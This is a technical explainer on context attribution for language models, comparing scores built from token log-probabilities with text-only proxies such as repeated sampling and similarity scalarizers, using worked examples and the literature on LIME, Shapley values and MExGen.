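# How closely text-only explanations of language models match explanations based on token probabilities

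## What token probabilities add to an explanation

A large language model takes a prompt, often a question together with a long document, and produces an answer. An attribution explains the answer by scoring how much each part of the prompt influenced it. Many methods compute these scores by removing a sentence, running the model again and measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls. This requires the probabilities the model computes as it generates text, but users of many commercial models see only the text. To attribute an answer, these users have to use a proxy for the probabilities, which may give different scores.

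Scores based on token probabilities measure what caused the model to make a statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates contributive attribution, which looks for the parts of a prompt that led the model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for parts that support the statement. The two give different results when a model misreads a sentence. Nothing in the prompt supports the resulting false statement, but removing the misread sentence would make the statement much less likely. If the model drew on its training instead of the prompt, no sentence should get a high contributive score.

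### From logits to the probability of an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a plain-language introduction, uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which comes to eight tokens. For the position after the prompt the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a vocabulary can hold 200,000 tokens. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

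P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm of this is the token's log-probability:

log P(t) = zₜ − C, where C = log Σₛ exp(zₛ)

A token that is certain to come next has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have negative values. In the Krusty Krab example the most likely next token is "No", at −1.02, or about 36%.

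Most answers are longer than one token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes a new set of probabilities for the next position, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the answer so far. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the mean. If y is the original answer, ℓ tokens long, and x is any version of the prompt, their measure is

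S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The answer stays fixed while the prompt changes, and S(x) falls when x lacks something the answer depended on. Taking the mean makes long and short answers comparable. It does not change the ranking of the sentences for a single answer, because it divides every score by the same ℓ.

### Turning drops in probability into scores

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, scores a sentence as S for the full prompt minus S for the prompt without that sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use the same difference in *AttriBoT*, but without dividing by length. They point out that the method requires one run of the model for each sentence plus one for the full prompt.

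In an invented example, a prompt contains three sentences, A, B and C, and a question that the model can answer only with "yes" or "no". Given the full prompt, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.90.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "yes" | Drop in log-probability | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | yes |
| A | 0.10 | 2.20 | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.12 | yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | yes |

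A's score is log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20, so removing A made the answer less likely by a factor of nine. Removing B made it less likely by a factor of only 1.125. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant when removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, so A qualifies and B does not. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts the same kind of scores into shares of the total and tests whether a passage has at least an equal share. An equal share here is a third, so A again qualifies, with 95% of the total, and B does not, with 5%.

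The last column shows what a user sees if the service returns only text and always picks the most likely answer. Removing A changes the answer, but the user can't tell whether the probability of "yes" fell to 0.49 or to 0.01. Removing B and removing C look the same, although one lowered the probability of "yes" and the other had no effect. Mindful Modeler likewise notes that when a closed model doesn't return log-probabilities, only changes in the top token are visible, and the explanation is rougher.

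Leave-one-out can also miss sentences that affect the answer. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and either is enough to keep the probability of "yes" at 0.90, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Methods that remove several parts at once can detect their combined effect.

One of them is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for classifiers in general. LIME removes random subsets of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear function that predicts the output from which parts were present. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original input, and the function's coefficients are the scores. The paper allows the output to be either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator of the predicted class, so LIME doesn't strictly need probabilities,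 but with an indicator each run of the model yields only one bit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapt the idea to generated text. They fit a linear function to log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the response, because p must stay between 0 and 1 and a linear function can go outside that range. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same transformation. Both works call the result "logit-scaled" probability, meaning the log-odds of this response against every other possible response, which is different from a token's logit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also push most coefficients to zero, since a statement usually depends on a handful of sentences. In one of their examples, 32 altered prompts were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

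Shapley values, from game theory, look at every combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of parts, S runs over all the subsets that leave out i, and f is the model's output when only the listed parts are present. In words: add the parts one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output moves when part i arrives, and average. For the two duplicate sentences, whichever comes first raises the log-probability by 2.20 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1.10. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for an empty one. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive scores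 have this property while also giving absent parts zero and never lowering a part's score when its contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. The price is a number of subsets that doubles with each added part, which is why practical versions sample or restrict them.

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all need a single number for each altered prompt. With log-probabilities, that number is S(x). Without them, the user needs what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer, a function that turns the output text into a number, for instance its similarity to the original answer. The same attribution method works with either number, so the resulting explanations can be compared directly.

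### What an outsider can obtain

White-box access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients. Log-probability access covers token probabilities and nothing deeper. Text-only access covers the generated text alone.

The literature has no settled names for these levels of access. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that depend on logits gray-box, reserves black-box for text-only use, and describes attribution in the text-only setting as largely unexplored. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses grey-box for access that includes some hidden activations as well as log-probabilities. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies "black-box"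 to an auditor who can read the probability of every token in a text of their choosing. A result for a "black-box" method may therefore depend on token probabilities that a text-only user doesn't have.

*Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing a model before and after further training, notes that providers also differ in how many top-ranked tokens they report log-probabilities for, and that a list may stop at five. Whether a short list is enough depends on the kind of answer.

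### Why a short list is enough for yes or no

For a question with two possible answers, subtract one log-probability from the other:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z_yes − C) − (z_no − C) = z_yes − z_no

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives the log-odds between them. Each log-probability differs from the token's logit by a constant that depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary. This constant is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. A user who receives log-probabilities for only a few top tokens can therefore recover the exact difference between two answers' logits, as long as both answers are on the list. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison of open and closed models on this identity. It limits the comparison to classification tasks, where the most likely tokens are nearly always a few variants of the answer labels.

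The log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), measure only the balance between the two answers. The list also contains log P(yes), which changes whenever probability shifts to an unrelated token, for example because the altered prompt makes the model more likely to open with "The". Unlike a single log-probability, the log-odds are also an exact linear function of the model's final internal representation.

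An attribution is then the change in log-odds. In the three-sentence example, the log-odds are 2.20 for the full prompt, −2.20 without A and 1.39 without B, so the scores are 4.39 for A, 0.81 for B and 0 for C. The order is the same as with log-probability, because both measures rise and fall with an answer's probability when two answers share all the probability. But B's score is 18% of A's in log-odds and only 5% in log-probability, so readers need to know which measure a comparison uses if it depends on the size of the scores.

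### Why open-ended text needs forced scoring

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. Given the full text, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about her birth, it answers "Not in the context". Scoring the removed sentence requires the probability of the original answer given the shortened text, which is calculated from the probability of "She", then of "was" after "She", and so on to the end of the answer.

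The top-ranked lists returned with the new answer do not include these numbers. At the first position, the list may or may not include "She" as an alternative to "Not". From the second position on, every listed probability is conditional on an answer that begins with "Not", so the lists do not give the probability of "was" after "She".

Forced scoring fills the gap by returning a probability for every token of the old answer, however improbable. The user submits the altered prompt with the old answer attached, and the model computes the probability of each answer token given everything before it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* notes that this takes one pass through the model and no text generation. People who run a model themselves can get these values with a setting. For example, NVIDIA's documentation page *Additional Outputs* lists an option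 in the company's software for running language models that returns log-probabilities for the input tokens. vLLM, another program for running open models, can return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each generated position. Some hosted services have also allowed forced scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored answers from the open model Granite-3.3 through an interface by requesting zero new tokens and the log-probabilities of the input.

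Where a service will continue a partly written answer, a user could rebuild forced scoring from short lists by feeding the old answer back one token at a time and looking up the next token in each list. This works until the next token is missing from the list. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the full vocabulary for this reason, since some altered prompts differ so much in meaning from the original that the old answer becomes very improbable. The missing values therefore cluster at the sentences whose removal lowers the old answer's probability most, which are the ones an attribution is meant to find. Chlenski and colleagues likewise expect many more missing values when they move from classification to open-ended text.

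### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is how closely a proxy's scores match the log-probability attribution. Faithfulness is how well an attribution predicts what the model does when the input changes. The fidelity gap is the loss in agreement or faithfulness when a proxy replaces the log-probability attribution, and the two losses can differ in size.

The three-sentence example shows how much the apparent agreement between the two methods depends on how it is measured. If a sentence scores 1 when removing it changes the answer text and 0 when it does not, the text-only scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. The log-probability scores are 2.20, 0.12 and 0. The rank correlation is 0.87, because the text-only scores tie B with C. The squared correlation, r², is above 0.99, because A's drop is much larger than the other two.

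Tests of faithfulness remove parts of the prompt and measure how the model's output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how much the log-probability of the response falls. They also remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and check whether ranking the trials by these sums matches ranking them by the probability of the response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw perturbation curves, which plot the change in the output as parts are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. In the example, both attributions rank A first, so the first step of the curve is identical. The curves can differ only at the second step, where the text-only user has to guess between B and C.

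An attribution can be highly faithful yet agree only moderately with another if both identify the same decisive sentence but rank the rest differently. This matters most in long prompts, where most sentences have little effect on the output and their order is close to arbitrary.

Some papers use "faithful" or "fidelity" to mean agreement. Liu and colleagues call an approximation faithful when it recovers the sentences that score highest under the target model's own leave-one-out attribution. The "attribution fidelity" of Chlenski and colleagues is agreement between two different models. Agreement and faithfulness are both separate from plausibility, the term that Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, and much of the field use for whether a person finds the highlighted sentences convincing. Many tests of faithfulness measure it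 using log-probability, which may favour attributions built from log-probability. Researchers also disagree about whether the log-probability attribution should be the reference at all.

### Where a gap can come from

Sampling noise is the easiest source to understand. A text-only user can run each altered prompt many times and count how often the original answer comes back. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses such counts to estimate token probabilities for models that do not report them. The estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be poor. With 20 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 is about 0.11, larger than the difference itself, so B would often look no different from C. With 10 runs and sentence A removed, "yes" has a 35% chance of never appearing, which would leave its estimated log-probability undefined.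 More runs reduce the error but cost more. Charnock and colleagues list lower variance among the benefits of giving outside evaluators log-probabilities.

More runs do not help when the proxy measures a different quantity from S(x). A similarity score compares the new answer with the old one, whereas S(x) measures how likely the old answer still is. If removing a sentence makes the model express the same point in different words, the probability of the original wording may fall sharply while the similarity stays high. If the removal makes the original answer less likely but does not change it, as with sentence B, the similarity does not change. A model's own account of which sentences mattered is even further from S(x), because it involves no change to the prompt.

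The remaining source of mismatch is the use of a different model. An open stand-in can score the closed model's answer exactly, with no noise and the right formula, but the scores can still reflect the stand-in's dependence on the prompt instead of the closed model's. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For the median pair of models, r² was 0.718 between their log-odds but 0.451 between their leave-one-out scores. Models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

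A proxy can have more than one of these faults. One of the scalarizers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues test uses an auxiliary language model to compute the probability of the old answer given the new answer as input, which is a different quantity from a different model. Rezaee and colleagues train a scorer on a closed model's outputs. It is also a separate network, and it rates how well a prompt and a response fit together, not how probable the response was.

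## Estimating probabilities by repeating the query

A text-only user can estimate the probability p of a short answer by p̂, the share of N repeated samples that match it. The samples have to come from the model at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting T that divides every logit before the softmax, and reported log-probabilities refer to T = 1. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/N

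Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the same estimate in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* to detect when a provider has altered a model. They point out that, for independent one-token answers, the answer frequencies contain all the information the samples provide about the probabilities. Reducing the error therefore requires more samples, not a cleverer analysis of the same N answers.

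### How many samples one sentence needs

In the three-sentence example, removing B lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.80. The estimated difference has variance (0.09 + 0.16)/N, where N is the number of samples for each version of the prompt. The true difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors when N is 100. Even then, the user would see a difference of at least two standard errors only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.10 as above it. An 80% chance of detecting B's effect at the usual 5% significance level requires about 200 samples per version.

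A prompt with 20 sentences needs 20 such comparisons. Even if none of the sentences had any effect, about one comparison would show a difference of two standard errors or more by chance. Raising the threshold to three standard errors removes most of these false alarms, but B then needs 225 samples per version.

The number of samples needed also depends on the initial probability. Removing B changes the log-odds by 0.81. Detecting a change of that size at two standard errors takes about 50 samples if the initial probability is 0.50, 100 if it is 0.90 and 8,300 if it is 0.999. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by 2.3, more than half of A's 4.39, yet takes about 540 samples to detect. In log-probability the same fall is only 0.009, far less than B's 0.12. When the initial probability is this high, matching an attribution based on log-odds is therefore much harder than matching one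 based on log-probability.

Chauvin and colleagues use this dependence to monitor models for changes. At temperatures near zero, a tiny change in the model visibly alters the output if the prompt's two most likely tokens are tied, but not if one token is the clear favourite. They therefore search for tied prompts, which reduces the cost of monitoring to a thirtieth of what earlier text-only methods required. Someone explaining a particular answer can't do this, because the prompt is already fixed.

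Raising the temperature can help, but lowering it does not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, warns against lowering it to reduce variance, since this changes the quantity being measured. At temperature 0, B and C look identical again. A higher temperature brings a lopsided choice closer to even. At T = 2, the log-odds between two one-token answers are half as large, so 0.999 and 0.99 become 0.969 and 0.909, and about 120 samples are enough instead of 540. The user then doubles the estimated log-odds to return to T = 1. This method doesn't work for longer answers, because temperature also changes the constant C at every position, and the user can't observe C.

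### Rare answers and zero counts

An attribution needs the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithm magnifies errors when the probability is small. An error of 0.01 hardly matters at 0.90, but at 0.02 it means the estimate is off by half. For large N the variance is roughly

Var(log p̂) ≈ (1 − p)/(Np)

| True probability | Standard error of log p̂, 100 samples | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that 100 samples never contain the answer |
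|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 11 | practically 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 900 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 1 | 9,900 | 37% |
| 0.001 | no useful value | 99,900 | 90% |

If the answer never appears in the samples, the logarithm of its estimated probability is undefined. A common fix is to add half an occurrence to the count of each of the two outcomes. This gives a log-probability of −3.7 for 0 hits in 20 samples and −5.3 for 0 in 100, so the sentence's score depends on how many samples the user drew. Reporting a bound is less misleading. If 100 samples contain no "yes", its probability is below 0.03 with 95% confidence, so the drop in log-probability from the original 0.90 is at least 3.4, which shows that the sentence mattered a great deal. But two sentences with zero counts tie, even if removing one leaves a probability of 0.01 and removing the other leaves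 one in a million.

Log-odds have this problem at probabilities near both 0 and 1. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.999, there is a 58% chance that "no" never appears in 540 samples. That many samples would be enough to detect the fall to 0.99, but if "no" never appears, the user can't calculate a finite estimate of the starting log-odds.

### Long answers

If the token probabilities in a 50-token answer have a geometric mean of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, so the model reproduces it word for word about once in 70,000 samples. Forced scoring computes its log-probability, −11.2, in a single pass.

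If a service will continue a partly written answer, the user can also rebuild forced scoring token by token, using samples instead of short lists. Taking 100 samples at each of the 50 positions requires 5,000 one-token requests and gives the total log-probability a standard error of about 0.35. This works far better than waiting for exact repeats of the whole answer. As with short lists, the method fails when the altered prompt makes even one token of the old answer very unlikely, because if that token never appears in the samples, the total log-probability is undefined.

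When only a short final answer matters, the user can ignore the wording that leads up to it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this to score the sentences in a model's reasoning. For each sentence, it generates 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it, then compares the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

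Log-probability access is less of an advantage when a model reasons before answering, because users have to sample with or without it. The probability of a final answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could precede it, and forced scoring handles only one line at a time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends repeated sampling for models that reason first. For models that answer at once, it recommends next-token probabilities, because they remove the sampling variance entirely.

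Counting also requires deciding which answers to treat as the same. Katz (2026) warns in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model spreads probability over variants of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". Merging the variants gives higher counts and smaller errors, but it also changes the quantity being estimated, since S(x) is the log-probability of one exact wording.

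### The bill for a 20-sentence prompt

Leave-one-out on a 20-sentence prompt uses 21 versions of the prompt, including the full one. Other methods use more.

| Method and target | Prompt versions | Requests per version | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, effects the size of B's | 21 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Leave-one-out, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 | 21 | 540 | 11,340 |
| Leave-one-out, 50-token answer, token by token | 21 | 5,000 | 105,000 |
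| Leave-one-out, 50-token answer, one exact repeat expected | 21 | 70,000 | 1.47 million |
| Exact Shapley values, effects the size of B's | 1,048,576 | 100 | 105 million |

With forced scoring, leave-one-out takes 21 passes. The row for exact repeats underestimates the number of requests needed, because removing an important sentence makes the original answer even rarer. Since every comparison uses the full prompt, sampling it more heavily than the altered prompts can slightly reduce the total. With 450 samples of the full prompt and 70 of each altered one, the total in the first row falls from 2,100 requests to 1,850.

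*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of methods with and without log-probabilities on a related task, detecting that a model has changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks based on the log-probabilities of one output token cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares sampled texts and $332 for one based on multiple-choice answers. The log-probability method was also the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.878 for multiple choice and 0.670 for sampled texts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The methods also use different prompts, so the roughly 1,000-fold difference in cost between the log-probability and sampled-text methods doesn't transfer directly to attribution.

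The same work shows that log-probabilities are also noisy. Over two weeks, the values GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages. Requests that share a batch affect one another, and successive requests may run on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues judge these fluctuations far smaller than the noise from sampling text, but computing the same log-probability attribution twice through a commercial service may still give slightly different results.

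### How closely sampled rankings follow the true ones

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, directly compared sampled estimates with true probabilities. They wanted to prove that one model derives from another by checking whether the suspected derivative assigns higher probability to texts that the original saw late in its training. The test uses only the ranking of the probabilities, so rough estimates may be enough. They took 3 million 16-token passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, and sampled the next token up to 16 times for each. They estimated the probability as the share of samples that matched the next token in the data.

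The rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The one-sample correlation is surprisingly high, given that a single sample can only sort passages into hits and misses. It suggests that many of the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which one sample can usually tell apart.

The passages were unrelated to each other, but an attribution ranks versions of one prompt, whose probabilities may be close together. With 16 samples per version, the counts in the three-sentence example would put B above C 71% of the time, tie them 15% and reverse them 14%. A correlation of 0.92 across passages therefore does not guarantee that two attributions will agree as closely.

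Sampling has also done well at predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask a model roughly 50 questions about its answer, such as whether it can explain it, and train a linear predictor on the probability of "yes" to each. Replacing GPT-3.5's reported probabilities with averages of samples drawn from them lowered AUROC by less than two points on a 100-point scale. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that uncertainty scores based on answer frequencies separated right from wrong answers about as well as scores based on logits. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the frequency-based scores were 1.2% better on average across six models.

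These tasks need less precise estimates. A few samples are enough to show whether a model is confident or divided between answers, and a predictor trained on many questions averages out the errors in each. Sam and colleagues prove that their predictor approaches the ideal one as long as the number of samples per question grows faster than the square root of the number of questions. Leave-one-out attribution can't average out errors this way, because each score depends on just two counts. Even for measuring confidence, *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) used 1,000 samples per question, after finding that too few noticeably hurt the results and that the gains from adding more tapered off.

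### Comparing whole sets of answers

Free-form answers seldom repeat exactly, so counting them is of little use. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) introduced in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compares a set of answers from before a change to the prompt with a set from after it. It builds on *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), which made this comparison for changes to a prompt in general. DBSA scores each word as follows:

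1. Replace the word with a close substitute. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest synonyms, for instance "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant" for "Defendant".
2. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the altered one, at temperature 1.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets: twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set.
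5. Pool the 80 answers, split them at random into two groups of 40, and compute the energy distance again. Do this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over all the substitutes and over every place where the word occurs.

Subtracting the within-set averages in step 4 separates real change from chance. If a model's answers vary widely within each set, answers from different sets will also lie far apart, and the subtraction cancels this out.

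For a yes-or-no question, the energy distance can be written in terms of token probabilities as 2d(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the change and d is the distance between the two answers. In the three-sentence example, removing B gives 1.6% of A's score, compared with 5% in log-probability and 18% in log-odds. The energy distance ranks removals in the same order as log-probability as long as every removal makes the answer less likely. But squaring discards the sign, so a word that made the answer less likely gets the same score as one that made it more likely by the same amount.

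Small samples also inflate the scores because the within-set averages include each answer's zero distance to itself, which makes the averages slightly too small. With 40 answers per set, C would score 0.009d on average despite having no effect, nearly half of B's true value of 0.02d. The random splits have the same bias, so the p-value is still valid.

The averaging in step 6 makes the test very conservative. If a word has no effect, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the mean of three independent ones falls below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 tries. This also makes real effects harder to detect. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words was significant, and Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable. But with 40 samples and averaged p-values, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

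They also report that the correlation between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's word scores fluctuates with few samples and stabilizes as the number of samples grows. In their comparison of seven models, the rank correlation between these two models' scores was only 0.14. Without a comparison of two runs of the same model, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

DBSA also measures something different from log-probability attribution. It replaces words instead of removing them, and it responds to any shift in the answers, whether or not the original answer became less likely. It would therefore not reproduce the log-probability scores even with unlimited samples.

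### Randomness in Shapley scores

Shapley values combine the outputs for many subsets of the prompt, and their guarantees depend on each subset having one fixed value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens when the outputs are random. The first guarantee to fail is that the scores add up to the difference between the values of the full prompt and the empty one. In that sum, the value of every intermediate subset appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the user queries the model again for each appearance, the two values differ and no longer cancel.

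Naudot and colleagues show that two other guarantees still hold: parts with equal contributions get equal scores, and a part that contributes nothing gets zero. Both require the measured outputs to be equal. Even if a sentence has no influence on the model's probabilities, the samples drawn with and without it will differ slightly, so it will usually get a nonzero score.

Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores all the guarantees. It also reduces the number of calls for n parts from n·2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from about 21 million to about 1 million for 20 sentences. The scores then add up exactly, but they describe one random draw, and a second run would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several outputs per subset makes the scores vary less between runs, and they still add up exactly if the user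 stores and reuses the averages instead of drawing new outputs each time.

The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini on lists of four to ten symptoms and took each answer's similarity to the original diagnosis as the value. The stored version stayed closest to the standard Shapley calculation as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated. The test was mild, with a temperature of 0.2, and the standard calculation used as the benchmark was itself random.

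The Shapley formula gives some subsets more weight than others, so noise in their outputs affects the scores more. Suppose a prompt has ten parts, each of the 1,024 subsets has one stored output, and all outputs are equally noisy. The outputs for the full prompt, the prompt without a given part, that part alone and the empty prompt then account for 86% of the variance in that part's score. Across all ten parts, these are only 22 different subsets. Taking 100 samples of each of them and one of every other subset reduces the variance about sevenfold, for roughly three times as many calls. Spreading the same number of calls evenly across all subsets would reduce it only threefold.

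Published error estimates for Shapley scores may leave this noise out. *MeClear* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which stored memories an AI agent should delete, takes the measured values as fixed and analyses only the error from sampling some of the possible orderings. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) addresses variation in the values themselves. It considers datasets whose contents are random and defines the mean and variance of the Shapley values across draws of the data. A text-only user can similarly repeat the whole calculation for a prompt with new outputs and report how much each score varies.

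## Scoring how much the answer text changes

Sampling every altered prompt dozens of times is expensive, so most text-only methods generate a single new answer per prompt and measure how far it differs from the original. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the full prompt and split the prompt into parts, such as sentences.
2. Remove one or more parts and generate a new answer.
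3. Turn the new answer into a number with a scalarizer, usually a measure of its similarity to the original answer.
4. Repeat this for many altered prompts and compute the scores with leave-one-out, LIME or Shapley values.

A log-probability attribution differs only in steps 2 and 3, where it uses forced scoring of the original answer instead.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the text-only version with a biography of Beyoncé. If the altered text still contains "Born and raised in Houston", the model repeats its original answer and the scalarizer returns 1.0. If only "Born in Houston" remains, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. If the text doesn't mention Houston, the answer is "Not in the context", which scores 0.01.

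Running their method, MExGen, once on log-probabilities and once on text gives the most direct measurement so far of what text similarity loses.

### Five text scalarizers

MExGen has five text scalarizers besides log-probability. In the table, y° is the original answer and y is the new one.

| Scalarizer | What it measures | Model that computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Mean log-probability of the tokens of y°, given the altered prompt | The model under explanation |
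| Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of y and y° | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| BERTScore | Similarity between the individual tokens of y and y° | deberta-v2-xxlarge-mnli |
| BARTScore | Mean log-probability of the tokens of y°, given y | distilbart-xsum-12-6 |
| Summarization variant | Mean log-odds of the tokens of y°, given y | distilbart-xsum-12-6 |
| Entailment log-odds | Log-odds that y and y° imply each other | deberta-v2-xxlarge-mnli |

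Embedding similarity reduces each answer to one vector. BERTScore keeps a vector for every token. It pairs each token of the new answer with the most similar token of the original and averages the similarities, which gives the precision P. Doing the same from the original to the new answer gives the recall R. The score combines them:

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

A new answer that merely leaves out a detail keeps a high precision but loses recall.

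For BARTScore, an auxiliary model computes S(x) with the new answer in place of the altered prompt. The summarization variant comes from the SHAP software library. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to read the library's code to learn how it handles models that return only text, and they found that its method is almost the same as BARTScore.

Entailment has a direction. "She was born and raised in Houston" implies "She was born in Houston", but the second doesn't imply the first. The score used in the experiments is therefore log(p/(1−p)), where p is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities of entailment in the two directions.

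The auxiliary models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they add little to the compute needed to query a large model. But all five scalarizers always give the same score to two altered prompts that produce the same text, like those without B and without C in the three-sentence example. A better similarity measure can't distinguish these prompts either.

### Where text and probability diverge

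Three invented cases show how much the two measures can differ. In each, a user removes one sentence, and the model always returns its most likely answer.

| Case | Probability of the original answer | Drop in log-probability | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening | 0.99 → 0.60 | 0.50 | None |
| Narrow flip | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.04 | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Rewording | 0.60 → 0.05 | 2.48 | Same meaning, different words |

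In hidden weakening, the model answers "Yes" both before and after the sentence is removed, so every text scalarizer gives the sentence a score of zero. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the most likely token stays the same as long as its lead over the other tokens exceeds the range of the changes in the logits. Here "Yes" starts with a lead of 4.60 over "No", and removing the sentence reduces that lead by 4.19, which is almost enough to change the answer.

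With two possible answers, the log-probability of the original answer can fall by at most 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) without changing the text, because the original answer has to keep more than half of the probability. The drop can be much larger for longer answers. If the probability of each token in a 20-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the text stays the same, but that exact answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

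In a narrow flip, the probabilities barely move but the answer text changes completely, so the sentence scores about as high as one that the answer really depended on.

Rewording also makes the log-probability attribution larger than the text-based one. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment but usually get different probabilities from a model. A doctor who wants to know what led to the recommendation may prefer the text-based score here.

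Similarity measures also have weaknesses. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of language models on two sets of Greek exams, found that every model's BERTScore on open questions fell between 64% and 71%, while scores from a language model acting as judge varied more. On one set of exams, Llama-8B got 65.68% from BERTScore and 30.81% from the judge. On the other, Gemma-4-26B got 69.36% from BERTScore and 83.46% from the judge.

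Compression alone wouldn't affect a ranking of sentences, which depends only on the order of their scores. But BERTScore can also get the order wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts from another model's activations. Rewarding it for a high BERTScore made the reconstructions slightly worse at preserving the gist and the details of the source. Rewarding it for preserving either one improved both but lowered BERTScore.

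### TokenSHAP and gSMILE

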